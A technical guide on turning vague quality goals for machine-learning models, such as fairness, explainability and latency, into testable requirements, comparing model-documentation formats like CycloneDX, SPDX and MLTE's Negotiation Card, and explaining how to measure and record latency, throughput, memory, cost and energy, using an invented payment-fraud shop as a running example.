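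All 22 agreed that considering quality attributes in testing finds more problems before release. Few people would disagree, and Lewis and colleagues did not count any problems found.

An older survey had similar results. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2023), in *Non-functional requirements for machine learning*, interviewed ten practitioners and then analysed up to 30 survey responses, nearly half of them from researchers. Respondents always rated accuracy and reliability at least medium. Most rated fairness medium or somewhat higher, and three considered explainability unimportant. Participants found both fairness and explainability hard to measure. Lewis and colleagues took some of their attributes from this Gothenburg study, so the attribute lists in the two surveys are not independent, although the surveys themselves were separate.

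Habibullah and colleagues also asked which part of a system people set quality requirements for. Eight of the ten interviewees said the model, whereas 21 of 29 survey respondents said the whole system and five said the model. If a product team and a model team differ in this way, each may expect the other to write down the limits. Asking where someone can test each attribute would reveal that misunderstanding.

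### Six parts of a testable requirement

After choosing its qualities, a team has a list of words such as "fairness", which nobody can test yet. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis et al., 2024) gives the example "The system shall be secure", but a developer can't work out what to build from that. A clearer requirement is that, under normal operation, the system grants access only to registered users. The developer then knows to build a login and a user registry, and a tester can try to get in without an account.

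They recommend the quality attribute scenario, a six-part form that software architects already use. They apply it to a hypothetical app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. One requirement is that the app should work equally well all over the garden, which they classify as fairness.

| Part | What it states | In the flower app |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | What happens | A photo of a flower arrives |
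| Source | Who or what causes it | A visitor, anywhere in the garden |
| Environment | Under which conditions | Normal operation |
| Artifact | Which part has to respond | The model |
| Response | What that part should do | Identify the flower |
| Response measure | How to tell whether it did | Correct at least 90% of the time, regardless of location |

A tester can derive most of the test from the scenario. The stimulus and its source determine the test data, here photos from the garden, grouped by section and in proportion to the flowers growing there. The response and its measure define the pass condition, an accuracy of at least 0.9 for each section. The environment determines what else the tester has to recreate, such as heavy traffic or faulty input. The artifact is always the model under test.

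Working through the steps also exposes problems with the requirement. If a small flower bed contributes only ten photos, the model passes with nine correct answers and fails with eight, so one photo can determine the result. The garden would need more photos from that bed, even if that gave the bed more than its share of the photos.

Brower-Sinning and colleagues work out four more cases for the same app:

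| Quality | Situation | Test data | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to blur | A visitor's photo is a bit blurry | Test photos with three degrees of added blur | As many correct answers as with sharp photos, according to a statistical test |
| Robustness to colour loss | A loaned device loses its red, green or blue channel | Three sets of test photos, each without one colour | As many correct answers as with full photos, according to the same test |
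| Performance on the device | The model runs on small, cheap devices | The ordinary test photos | At most 30% of the processor, 512 MB of memory and 128 GB of disk space |
| Interpretability | The app shows which features it used to recognise the flower | The ordinary test photos | A heat map of the most informative pixels with every answer |

These conditions are much better than "robust" or "interpretable", but some are weaker than they seem. The blur test checks for a statistically significant difference between results on sharp and blurred photos. If the model identifies 45 of 50 sharp photos and 40 of 50 blurred ones, it makes twice as many mistakes on the blurred photos, but a tester might well pass it because the difference is not significant (p is about 0.16). Using fewer photos makes the test easier to pass. It would be safer to state the largest acceptable drop, say two percentage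 points, and require enough photos to detect it.

The processor limit is supposed to ensure a reasonable response time, but nobody measures the response time. A model could use 30% of the processor and still keep a visitor waiting for five seconds. The interpretability test checks that a heat map exists, not that visitors learn anything from it.

A numerical target can also be impossible to test in practice. *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) gives the example of a car's lane-detection model that must reach an F-score of 99.99999%. The F-score combines two measures of accuracy into one. Treated as a simple success rate, this target allows one error in ten million. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets it, testers would have to run the model on about 30 million labelled examples without a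 single error.

### The three payment-fraud requirements

The invented shop's three limits fit the same form. Everything in this table is invented, including the traffic figure.

| Part | Latency | Fairness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | A request to screen a payment | A legitimate payment | A payment that the model declines |
| Source | The checkout | A customer in group A or group B | The checkout |
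| Environment | Up to 50 payments a second | Normal operation, with the decision threshold the shop will use | Normal operation |
| Artifact | The fraud model and the software that prepares its input | The fraud model | The fraud model and the software that words its reasons |
| Response | It returns a verdict | It accepts or declines the payment | It returns three reasons with the decline |
| Response measure | The p99 latency, from the checkout's request to the reply, is at most 100 ms | The shares of legitimate payments declined in the two groups differ by at most 0.5 percentage points | 100% of declines come with three stated reasons |

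The vague versions of these requirements fail in different ways.

The requirement "the model must be fast" is open to dispute because it doesn't specify how to measure speed. Suppose 95 of 100 requests take 25 milliseconds and the other five take 325. The model team reports that the model is fast because the average is 40 milliseconds, but the product team finds that one checkout in 20 stalls for about a third of a second. The scenario settles the disagreement by setting a limit on 99th-percentile latency (p99). The model fails because its p99 of 325 milliseconds exceeds that limit.

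To test the requirement "The model must be fair", the model team might compare how often the model declines payments from each group. This comparison can miss a difference in wrongful declines. Suppose the model declines 200 of 10,000 payments in each group, but 50 of the declined payments in group A were legitimate, compared with 150 in group B. The model has wrongly declined about 0.5% of legitimate payments in group A and 1.5% in group B, which is twice the permitted gap.

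A requirement that says only "fair" doesn't specify what to test. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, concluded that people can define fairness for the training data, the learning algorithm, the model, its results or the whole system. A model team could balance its training data between the two groups and sincerely report that it had met the requirement.

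A data scientist might respond to the requirement "The model must be explainable" with a chart of the inputs that influence the model most across all payments. The chart explains the model in a sense, but it doesn't help an employee tell a customer why the shop declined a particular payment.

Comparing the scenarios also shows where they affect each other. The latency scenario requires a verdict within 100 milliseconds, and the explainability scenario adds three reasons to every decline, which leaves open whether the reasons must also meet that limit. If the model declines 2% of payments and the reasons take a long time to compute, the slowest 1% of requests will all be declines, and the time needed for the reasons will determine the p99. The shop could allow the reasons to arrive later, or accept a simpler method of producing them. Brower-Sinning and colleagues recommend scenarios partly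 because they reveal such trade-offs early, while the design is still easy to change.

In the latency scenario, timing from the checkout includes the network, so the model team can check only its own share of the 100 milliseconds before the product team connects the model.

Brower-Sinning and colleagues report good experiences at one organisation, where several modelling teams adopted the approach as part of MLTE, an open-source testing tool. The teams said the approach made data scientists think beyond accuracy and helped them identify more of the relevant requirements. But Brower-Sinning and colleagues give no figures, and they helped to develop MLTE.

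Scenarios take time to write, so a team shouldn't write one for each of the 30 attributes. The 2024 framework by Habibullah and colleagues ends with a comparable template of 12 fields, including separate ones for the measurement and its target. The five practitioners who reviewed the framework liked it overall, but three said that filling in the template for every requirement would be difficult and slow. A sensible compromise is to go through the whole checklist once and write scenarios only for the qualities whose failure would block the product's release.

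The invented shop also has to state what share of fraud the model must catch. Without that requirement, a program that instantly approved every payment would meet all three limits, because it would be fast, would never wrongly decline anyone and would never have to explain a decline to a customer.

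## Choosing a document format that can hold the requirements

The invented shop now has three scenarios for its fraud model and needs somewhere to record them. Several organisations have published formats for documenting models, and using one instead of designing its own saves a team time if its readers already know the layout. Nearly all of these formats have room for test results, but very few have a field for the limit that a result must meet.

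### Seven candidates

The original model card and IBM's FactSheet are the oldest candidates. A Hugging Face card is mostly free text, usually written from a template, with a header of labelled entries that software can read, such as the licence, languages and training datasets.

According to NVIDIA's *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, the company's extended model card, Model Card++, adds four subcards to the usual overview: Bias, Explainability, Privacy, and Safety and Security.

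CycloneDX and SPDX are standards for bills of materials. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a product. A company can search it when, for example, somebody finds a security hole in a widely used library. Both standards now treat machine-learning models as components too.

The last candidate is the Negotiation Card in MLTE, an open-source testing tool. Model developers and stakeholders use it to record what they have agreed on.

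| Format | Fairness | Explainability | Latency and resources | Required values | Machine readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model card | Error rates by group and combination of groups | Optional, no section of its own | None | None | None |
| Hugging Face card | Free text on bias and risks | Optional free text | Free text, mostly about training | None | Header only |
| FactSheet | Questions about bias | Whether outputs are explainable, and to whom | Latency, throughput, availability | None | None |
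| NVIDIA Model Card++ | Bias subcard, with a metric "if measured" | Explainability subcard | Performance indicators | None | Through NVIDIA's generator |
| CycloneDX 1.7 model card | Groups at risk, benefits, harms, remedies; results by group | No field | Any named metric; energy use | None in the card itself | Full |
| SPDX 3.0.1 AI profile | No field for the model; known bias for datasets | Text field | Any named metric; energy use | None | Full |
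| MLTE Negotiation Card | A scenario | A scenario | A scenario; production hardware | Yes | Full, but mostly text fields |

The shop could write "p99 latency: 70 ms measured, 100 ms required" as free text under any heading of a Hugging Face card, and a person would understand it. But CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* describes these cards as mostly unstructured, and a program that blocks releases when the model is too slow can't rely on finding that line.

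A section can also cover less than its heading suggests. NVIDIA's Explainability subcard covers example domains, intended users, decision logic and compliance review, so it mainly explains the model in general. The shop's requirement is about the reasons given with each declined payment, so it would need its own line. Answers can also be too short to be useful. In one published example, NVIDIA's *Privacy Subcard*, many are just "Yes", "No" or "N/A". The shop's product team would learn nothing from a "Yes" next to "Explainable?".

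### Room for limits in CycloneDX and SPDX

CycloneDX added AI support in version 1.5, in June 2023, and reached version 1.7 in October 2025. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7 as a formal standard.

Each result in a CycloneDX model card has a type and a value, and can have a slice (the part of the data it applies to) and a confidence interval. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a word error rate of 3.2% on the slice "General English". Because the type is free text, all the invented shop's measured values would fit. The shop could enter "p99 latency" with 70 ms, "legitimate payments declined" with 1.2% for group A and 1.6% for group B, and "declines with three reasons" with 98%.

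The 100-millisecond limit is harder to place. The shop could attach it as a custom property, but other companies' software wouldn't know that the property sets a limit for the p99 result. CycloneDX also has a separate "declarations" part for claims, evidence and conformance to requirements. The shop could define its three limits there and declare that the model meets two of them. This is closer to what the shop needs, but the project introduced attestations to digitise audits, and a data scientist with three limits to record would probably find them cumbersome.

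A fixed structure doesn't guarantee sensible content either. In one example in the *Authoritative Guide*, the language model Qwen-7B scores 58.2 on a test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which doesn't contain the score. The example seems to apply the margin of 0.72 to the 95% confidence level by mistake. Applied to the score, the margin gives an interval from 57.48 to 58.92. Every field in the entry has the right format, so a program that checks only the format would accept it.

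SPDX's *AI* describes its profile as a standardised way to document AI software packages. Metrics are pairs of names and values, much as in CycloneDX. The field "metricDecisionThreshold" holds the decision threshold behind a metric, like the smile detector's 0.5, and not the missing limit. If the shop entered 100 ms there, other software would misread it. The group that maintains the profile also lists "runtime requirements" among its subjects, but it groups these with dependencies, so they probably concern the software a model needs to run.

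Newer versions of CycloneDX and SPDX may be more useful. CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma approval expected in December. This version links business objectives to use cases and use cases to requirements, mainly so that coding agents can find out why a piece of software exists. SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate of version 3.1 in January and warned that some features may change before the stable release. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a new safety profile, for evidence that a system conforms to safety standards, and plans for a second release candidate. Neither announcement mentions a field for a limit on a model's fairness or latency, so a team shouldn't wait for these versions to record its requirements.

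### The Negotiation Card's fields

The Negotiation Card has four parts.

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| System | Goals, each with metrics and baselines; type of machine-learning problem; task; usage context; risks of false positives, of false negatives and of other wrong results |
| Data, for each dataset | Description; source; classification (such as personal health information); access; labels and the share of the data each accounts for; labelling method; rights; policies; and for each data field its name, description, type, and expected, missing and special values |
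| Model | Computing resources for development; deployment platform; how the product will reach the model, such as through an API; name, description and type of each input and output; computing resources for production |
| System requirements, for each requirement | ID; quality; stimulus; source of the stimulus; environment; response; response measure; and the full statement |

In both entries for computing resources, the team lists the GPUs, CPUs, memory and storage that the model needs. The underlying schema, which MLTE publishes as code, has a few more fields, including each dataset's purpose and the model's origin.

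Required values for fairness, explainability and latency belong in the last part. As the team fills in the fields, MLTE assembles them into a sentence, and the team edits the fields until the sentence is clear. The ID links each requirement to its test cases, so a tester can see which requirements are still untested.

The form has no field for the artifact, the scenario part that names what has to respond, presumably because in MLTE this is taken to be the model. The invented shop's latency limit also covers the software that prepares the model's input, and its explainability limit also covers the software that puts the reasons into words. If the shop doesn't mention these components in the response, the model team may test the model alone.

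The fields for goals could also confuse readers. In MLTE's example, the metric is "Accuracy above 90%" at matching voices, and the baseline is human accuracy of about 60%. A reader could take either number as the minimum accuracy required for release, so the team should state which one applies.

MLTE's example response-time requirement limits inference time to five seconds. Read literally, this applies to every request, so one slow answer in a million would violate it. The shop's p99 limit is more realistic, and it also includes a traffic level.

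Finally, the schema has no fields for an owner or a review date, and it allows the team to leave every field blank. MLTE stores measured values elsewhere, so a team that uses only the Negotiation Card has the limits but not the results, which is the opposite of the problem with an ordinary model card.

### Extracting requirements from existing cards

A team that already has a model card may hope to find its requirements there. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) examined how much such a team would find in ten model cards and ten datasheets, the equivalent documents for datasets. The cards described models as different as Llama 2, a family of language models, and RoentGen, which generates artificial chest X-rays.

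Peng and colleagues took their criteria from the international standard on requirements engineering. A sentence was relevant to requirements if it concerned, for example, the model's purpose, abilities, performance, limitations, interfaces or evaluation. Descriptions of the model's internal design, general background, hopes for future work and authors' names usually did not count. A partly relevant sentence counted as half a sentence.

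On average, 83% of a model card's sentences were relevant (range 70% to 95%), compared with 88% for datasheets. Peng extracted the requirements, and the other two researchers each reviewed a random tenth of the extraction. After the first round, the three wrote down stricter criteria. In the second round, one reviewer disagreed with 10 of 331 extracted requirements and the other with 17. These rates are low, but people tend to agree more when they check someone else's decisions than when they start from scratch.

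Peng and colleagues looked for high-quality documentation among papers that cite the original proposals, and they acknowledge that the result may be optimistic. Even these documents were often repetitive and mixed broad aims with minor technical details. In one datasheet for chest X-rays, the same point about labels from radiologists appears in three different wordings.

The researchers then tried to rewrite the relevant sentences using three established templates:

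- EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, has five sentence patterns. One of them has the form "When this event happens, the system shall do that".
- Rupp's template has nine patterns, and writers can choose "should" or "may" as well as "shall".
- Volere is a longer form with fields for matters such as the reason for a requirement, its acceptance criteria and its dependencies. It also has room for "external factors", which are facts that affect requirements without being requirements, such as risks and open issues.

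The averages in this table follow from the published figures for each document, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Template | Relevant content captured, model cards | Relevant content captured, datasheets |
|---|---|---|
| EARS | 60% (37–79%) | 63% (48–76%) |
| Rupp's template | 63% (41–79%) | 67% (53–80%) |
| Volere, as requirements | 48% (23–73%) | 60% (43–74%) |
| Volere, as external factors | 52% (27–77%) | 40% (26–57%) |

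EARS and Rupp's template worked well for inputs and outputs, licences, intended users and evaluation metrics. They worked badly for limitations, because they prescribe what a system shall do, while a limitation describes what it doesn't do or what nobody has tested. For example, Llama 2 was tested only in English, according to its card. Writing this as "The model shall be tested in multiple languages" would leave out the limitation, and "The model shall be tested only in English" would make it a requirement.

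A requirements format can also lose uncertainty. One datasheet describes its dataset as "believed to be more representative". The only modal verb in EARS is "shall", so it can't express that doubt, but Rupp's template can preserve some of it.

Volere captured all the relevant content of model cards, but on average about half of it fell under external factors. Its categories are also too general for machine learning. For example, a rule about training data sources and a rule about evaluation metrics were both classified as "solution constraints".

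### Relevant sentences are not requirements

Rewriting a sentence in EARS form doesn't show that it was a requirement, so the 83% figure is not the share of a model card that consists of requirements. One card in the sample describes a language model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that its developers trained with human feedback. In EARS form, this became "The model shall be a 1.3B parameter Transformer model trained with human feedback." The model automatically meets this requirement because the requirement was derived from its description. Somebody may have needed a model of exactly that size, but the original sentence doesn't show that.

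The same conversion could do harm in the invented shop. The sentence "The p99 latency was 70 ms" is relevant because it gives a performance figure that anyone can check. Converted, it becomes "The p99 latency shall be at most 70 ms". If the model team then trained a larger model that caught more fraud but had a p99 latency of 90 ms, the new model would fail a requirement that nobody set, even though the checkout allows 100 ms.

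The limit has to come from the checkout and can't be derived from the card. However, the product team can use the card to work out what to ask. For example, an entry about testing in one language should prompt the team to ask which languages its customers use. Peng and colleagues suggest using their criteria as a checklist for reading cards this way, which seems a better use of their results than automatic conversion.

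### Extending the card or writing a second document

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, propose that model cards evolve into standardised requirements documents with a finer structure, perhaps one that software can also read. They compared ethical guidelines, published cards and three documentation formats, including Explainability Fact Sheets, a specialised format from the University of Bristol. They argue that developers may treat cards as marketing, while users need specific information to comply with new laws. A finer structure would remind developers of the topics they now leave out.

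In *MLTEing Models*, the paper that introduced MLTE, Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023) object that model cards and datasheets focus on models and datasets, not on the requirements these must meet. A card therefore can't ensure that anybody verifies a requirement. They proposed a separate specification, with tools to test the model against it.

In their process, the model team and its customers first agree on accuracy goals, and the team works on the model until it exceeds an agreed baseline. They then meet again to agree on other requirements, such as robustness, fairness and running costs. After the team has tested the model against these, the tool combines the specification and the results in a report.

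The two positions are closer than they look because "requirement" means something different in each. The 43 requirements that Puhlfürß and colleagues list apply to the documentation. One is "Explain how explanation quality was tested", which a developer could meet in full by describing a test that the model failed. Maffey and colleagues mean requirements on the model, such as a maximum latency. A team can therefore want both a card that must report fairness results and a second document that specifies the largest gap allowed in those results, without contradiction.

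The original cards contain no limits, but anyone can add a column for them. The better argument for a separate specification is that software can test a model against it. In the first version of MLTE, however, the specification was a list of properties, such as "TaskEfficacy" and "TrainingComputeCost", without numbers. Model developers defined the acceptable values in separate functions called validators, so a product team could have approved the specification without seeing any limits. The response measure in the Negotiation Card largely solves this problem. Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated their approach empirically when they published it, and Puhlfürß and colleagues did not test theirs on a project, so neither group has shown that its documents work better.

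### Three designs

A team can add fields to the card, link the card to a separate requirements document, or keep one record and generate both documents from it.

Adding fields to the model card takes the least work. The invented shop needs one more column, which puts the required 100% next to the measured 98%, and it has only one file to keep current. The disadvantage is that different people own the two columns, which change at different times.

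With two documents, each team can maintain its own. To link them reliably, the card should cite each requirement by its ID, and the requirements document should name the model version that the team tested. Readers have to open both to find out whether the model is good enough. The documents can also become inconsistent if the teams neglect them, as both groups did on the court project in Rio de Janeiro.

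Keeping the requirements in a single record avoids copying them between documents. Each entry would contain the ID, the scenario, the required and measured values, the owner, and who may see it. Software would then produce from it a short card for outsiders and a full table for the two teams.

NVIDIA's card generator searches a project's code and documents, and a language model extracts the information for the card. The output is JSON, a common format for structured data, and NVIDIA then produces the four subcards from the same content. Classmethod's *Detecting Documentation Gaps Before AI Model Release* adds that the JSON complies with CycloneDX and that the tool turns it into readable text afterwards. But the generator can only extract what people have already written, so it will miss the 100-millisecond limit if nobody at the shop has recorded it.

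CycloneDX has similar plans for version 2.0. "Perspectives" will show each audience the parts of a document that matter to it, in that audience's vocabulary. Several parties can also make claims about the same product in one document, each under its own name. For example, the shop's model team and product team could each record a measured latency, and a difference between the two would be a useful warning that the teams time it differently.

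A shared record requires software, and any mistake in it appears in every document. A wrong visibility setting could also publish an internal limit.

### Public readers and reused models

People outside the company need different information than the two teams do. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten experts about a standard model card. One, a policy researcher, called it "fantastic for an engineer" but was unsure what the engineer's client would need. Others complained about jargon, or compared the card to a summary of an academic paper. A second set of columns with internal limits would make such a card harder to read. In NVIDIA's market research, respondents most wanted information about performance and licensing, and a card can supply both without stating any limits.

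Some limits are of little interest to outsiders, and others are sensitive. Customers have no use for the invented shop's latency limit. If the shop published the minimum share of fraud that its model must catch, fraudsters would learn how much fraud it is prepared to miss. The fairness limit is a harder case. Publishing it invites the question of why the shop tolerates any gap at all, which a lawyer may want to avoid. But the customers whose payments the model wrongly declines have a good claim to know what the shop considers acceptable, and a measured gap of 0.4 percentage points means little to them without it. The shop should probably publish this limit with the result. (Where a regulator prescribes a form, the shop has less choice.)

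Reuse is a stronger reason to separate the documents. Suppose the shop also uses its fraud model at its store tills and for subscription payments it processes overnight. All the figures are invented.

| Product | Required p99 latency | Measured p99 latency | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online checkout | 100 ms | 70 ms | Yes |
| Store tills | 50 ms | 85 ms | No |
| Overnight subscriptions | 10 minutes | 400 ms | Yes |

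Every row uses the same model, but both the limits and the measured values differ. The tills have slower network connections, and the overnight job runs on cheaper machines. A single "measured latency" on the model's card would therefore be wrong for at least two of the products. The card should give the latency under stated test conditions, and each product's requirements document should give the limit and the latency in that product. The model team also shouldn't have to revise the card each time someone finds another use for the model.

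For one internal product, an extended card with both columns is enough, and a second document would mostly add work. Once the model has outside readers or is used in a second product, the limits should move into a separate document for each product. A single record makes sense when the model team retrains often or serves so many products that copying values by hand causes mistakes. An organization can prepare for these changes with little effort by giving each requirement an ID on the first day and keeping that ID when the requirement moves.

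## Recording latency, throughput and resource limits

Latency varies between requests, even when the model and the machine stay the same. The invented fraud model checks a payment immediately if it arrives at a quiet moment, but at busier times the payment has to wait behind several others. The 70 milliseconds on the model's card summarises many thousands of different times, so readers need to know how the team arrived at it.

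### Median, p95 and p99

Mean latency hides the slowest requests, as in the example of the checkout that stalled one time in 20. It doesn't describe the usual request either. Baseten's *1.4 Measuring Latency and Throughput*, part of a textbook from a company that runs models for others, points out that a few slow requests generally pull the mean above the median, which is the time that half of all requests do not exceed. Modular, another company in the field, recommends the mean for monitoring trends over time, which is reasonable, but other figures are more useful in the limited space of a model card.

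A card should give the median, 95th percentile (p95) and 99th percentile (p99) latency. Suppose these are 10, 45 and 70 milliseconds for the fraud model. If a retrained version has the same median but a p99 of 140 milliseconds, the team knows to look for what is delaying a small share of payments.

Measuring a p99 reliably takes many requests, because only one in a hundred is slower. The industry group MLCommons runs MLPerf Inference, a set of standard speed tests for machines that run trained models. Under an early version of the MLPerf rules, a p99 needs about 263,000 requests, compared with 24,000 for the 90th percentile. The p99 figure comes from the usual formula for a proportion, n = z²p(1 − p)/m², where z is 2.576 for 99% confidence, p is 0.99, and the margin m is 0.05 percentage points. At 50 payments a second, the shop's test would take about an hour and a half.

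Published latency figures don't always rest on much data. *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025), a test of the language model GPT-OSS 120B on two graphics processors, gives 890.51 milliseconds as both the mean and the p95 of one waiting time. This exact match suggests that the testers timed a single request.

### Test conditions

| Condition | Why it changes the latency |
|---|---|
| Hardware | A faster processor, or more of them, shortens the calculation |
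| Numerical precision | Storing the model's numbers with fewer digits saves memory and often time, but can change the answers |
| Batch size | Processing several requests together gets more done, but some requests wait for others |
| Load | Requests queue when they arrive faster than the machine can deal with them |
| Input and output length | A long text or purchase history takes more work than a short one |
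| Cold or warm start | The first request after a restart may have to wait while the machine loads the model |
| Start and end of timing | Preparing the input and crossing the network can take longer than the model itself |

NVIDIA records the hardware, the number of simultaneous requests, the input and output lengths, the software, the precision and the date with each of its own benchmark results. A team could copy that list but would have to add the last two rows of the table.

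Testers often leave out cold starts. NVIDIA's *RAG Performance Measurement Methodology*, for example, counts only runs after a warm-up. This is reasonable for a service that is always busy, but a shop that adds machines for the first day of a sale will have its cold starts when traffic is heaviest, so it should report them separately.

Confusion between teams is greatest over when timing starts and ends. *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), a draft written for the IETF, the internet's main standards body, compares two places to measure the same wait. A timer at the customer's end includes time spent in the network, the gateway, the firewall, the queue and the model's processing of the input, while a timer at the model's software includes only the queue and the processing. The draft concludes that nobody can compare the results without a statement of where the timer is.

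### Load and throughput

Throughput, the number of requests handled in a given time, depends on how long customers are willing to wait. Suppose the invented shop's machine handles one payment at a time, taking 8.6 milliseconds on average, and payments arrive at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to verdict is 8.6/(1 − u) milliseconds, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. The p99 is 4.6 times that average.

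| Payments per second | Machine busy | p99 latency |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43% | 70 ms |
| 70 | 60% | 100 ms |
| 80 | 69% | 127 ms |
| 100 | 86% | 283 ms |

The useful throughput figure for the card is the highest rate at which the system still meets its latency limit. With the shop's limit, that is about 70 payments a second, although the machine could in principle process 116. If a card listed "116 payments per second" and "p99 latency: 70 ms" on separate lines, both figures would be correct, but no customer would get both at once.

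### Timing for text generators

A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and users can start reading before it has finished, so a single latency figure is too crude. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026) defines time to first token, in a companion draft, as the time from the start of the request until the first output token arrives. Time per output token is the average interval between tokens once the first has arrived. In an example from BentoML, which makes software for running models, the first of 220 tokens arrives after 80 milliseconds and the last after 2,200, so the time per output token is (2,200 − 80)/219, or 9.68 milliseconds.

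A product may still need a limit on the total time. Baseten's example is a model that calls another program, which can't do anything with half an instruction. If a card sets separate limits for the two token times and 99% of requests meet each one, up to 2% of requests may miss at least one. BentoML therefore also measures the share of requests that meet every limit.

### The MLPerf limits

MLPerf's latency limits are a good example of a complete requirement. A record thirty organisations submitted results to the current round, v6.1, in September 2026 (Digital Matters, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026). MLCommons (2026) published the limits below for two language models in the previous round, v6.0. NVIDIA lists the same limits for DeepSeek-R1's server test beside its newer results.

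| Model and test | Time to first token (p99) | Time per output token (p99) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | At most 2 s | At most 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | At most 1.5 s | At most 15 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | At most 3 s | At most 80 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | At most 2 s | At most 15 ms |

The rules also specify the workload for each measurement. For GPT-OSS 120B, the system summarises medical articles, with an average of 5,000 input tokens and 1,250 output tokens. It must also reach a minimum accuracy on three sets of harder problems, including 82.92% on competition mathematics. The average length of its summaries must stay within 10% of a reference version's, so a submitter can't gain speed by shortening the answers. A summary of average length that only just met both latency limits would take 103 seconds in the server test and 21 seconds in the interactive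 test.

Tight limits reduce throughput. In v6.0, NVIDIA reported 2.49 million tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 without a latency limit, 1.56 million with the server limits and 0.25 million with the interactive ones. The results come from several entries, so differences between the systems may explain part of the drop. (GPT-OSS 120B was slightly faster with the server limits than without any, which the limits can't explain.)

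A team should copy the form of these requirements but not the numbers. MLCommons chose limits of 6 seconds and 175 milliseconds for a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, to balance long inputs against practical usability, without a particular product in mind. The fraud model also needs only one time limit, because it gives a single verdict. Earlier benchmark rounds had single limits of this kind, such as 15 milliseconds for classifying an image.

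### Five calls in one checkout

The invented shop's checkout makes five calls to other software: the fraud check, stock level, delivery price, tax and bank authorisation. If each call meets its limit 99% of the time and slow calls occur independently, the chance that all five are on time is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. About one checkout in 20 therefore has at least one slow call, even though every team can truthfully report that it met its p99 limit.

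Calls that use the same server or network tend to be slow together, which would lower the share, at the extreme to 1%. The share can't exceed 5%, however much or little the slow calls overlap.

If the checkout makes its five calls at once, it has to wait for the slowest. To keep 99% of checkouts free of slow calls, each call must be on time in 99.8% of cases, because 0.998⁵ is about 0.99. With latencies distributed as in the queue above, this amounts to lowering the fraud model's p99 limit from 100 milliseconds to about 74, which the model would meet with 4 milliseconds to spare. Measuring the 99.8th percentile with the same relative precision would take about 1.3 million requests, or more than seven hours at 50 payments a second. The shop could also let some calls be slow more often than others. If the other four are each on time in 99.9% of cases, the model needs to be on time in only 99.4%.

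If the checkout makes its calls one after another, fast calls can make up for a slow one. Five calls that all behaved like the fraud check would have a combined p99 of about 175 milliseconds, half the sum of their individual p99s. The invented shop makes its calls this way, so it keeps the model's p99 limit of 100 milliseconds, and the product team tests the total separately.

### Whether latency belongs on a model's card

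Many engineers would object to recording latency on a model's card because it is a property of the system that runs the model, and they have good evidence. The software company Red Hat tuned its serving setup for GPT-OSS 120B and cut the p99 time to first token from 3.4 to 2.1 seconds, enough to bring the same model within MLPerf's 3-second limit. Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, part of a guide to documenting AI systems, adds that latency changes again when a team connects models into a larger system. MLPerf fixes the model to compare machines, and its latest round includes a test that times a whole chain of models, from searching a document collection to writing the answer.

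Latency also depends on the model. On the same machine, a model that needs ten times as much calculation per request will normally be slower, and a product team wants to know this before it buys anything. So the card can still report latency for a reference configuration, meaning one fully described setup, and leave the limit to each product, as with the fraud model that the shop reuses at its tills. Oracle's *OpenAI gpt-oss-20b (New)* does this for a model that Oracle offers to its customers, listing latency and throughput by the number of simultaneous requests, for prompts that average 480 tokens and responses that average 300. Customers can use these averages to check whether the figures are a reasonable starting point for their own traffic, which they wouldn't be for prompts of 20,000 tokens.

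A reference figure helps a team reject a clearly unsuitable model early, but confirming that a promising one will meet the limit takes a test on the product's own machines. The figure also needs a date, because it becomes outdated when the serving software improves, as Red Hat's result shows.

### Memory, cost and energy

Memory is the simplest of the three to record. GPT-OSS 120B has 117 billion parameters, which take up 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 59 at 4 bits. It uses only 5.1 billion of them for any one token, which reduces computation, but the machine normally has to hold them all in memory. The card should therefore give peak memory at a stated precision and name the measurement method. For their flower app, Brower-Sinning and colleagues measured processor use with the command ps, memory with pmap, and disk space by adding up file sizes.

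Cost per request is the hourly price of the machine divided by the number of requests it handles in an hour. If the example shop pays $1.80 an hour for a machine that screens 50 payments a second, 1,000 payments cost one cent to screen. At night, when the same machine screens one payment a second, 1,000 payments cost 50 cents. Like a latency figure, a cost figure is uninformative without the load, and it also needs a date because prices change.

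Energy use per payment also depends on throughput. A machine that draws 360 watts at 50 payments a second uses 7.2 joules per payment. If it still draws 250 watts at 10 payments a second, it uses 25 joules per payment.

CycloneDX and SPDX have fields for energy use, and MLPerf's power measurements are a sound way to fill them. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines these measurements as the average power that the entire system draws at the wall socket during the test. MLCommons considers the result valid for that benchmark only, and it doesn't check other power figures, such as the rating of a power supply. But comparable numbers are still hard to find. Digital Matters noted that the MLCommons announcement of v6.1 contained no energy or cost figures. Manufacturers tend to publish ratios. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported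 a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt over the previous generation of hardware, but that ratio alone isn't enough to calculate the energy used by one request.

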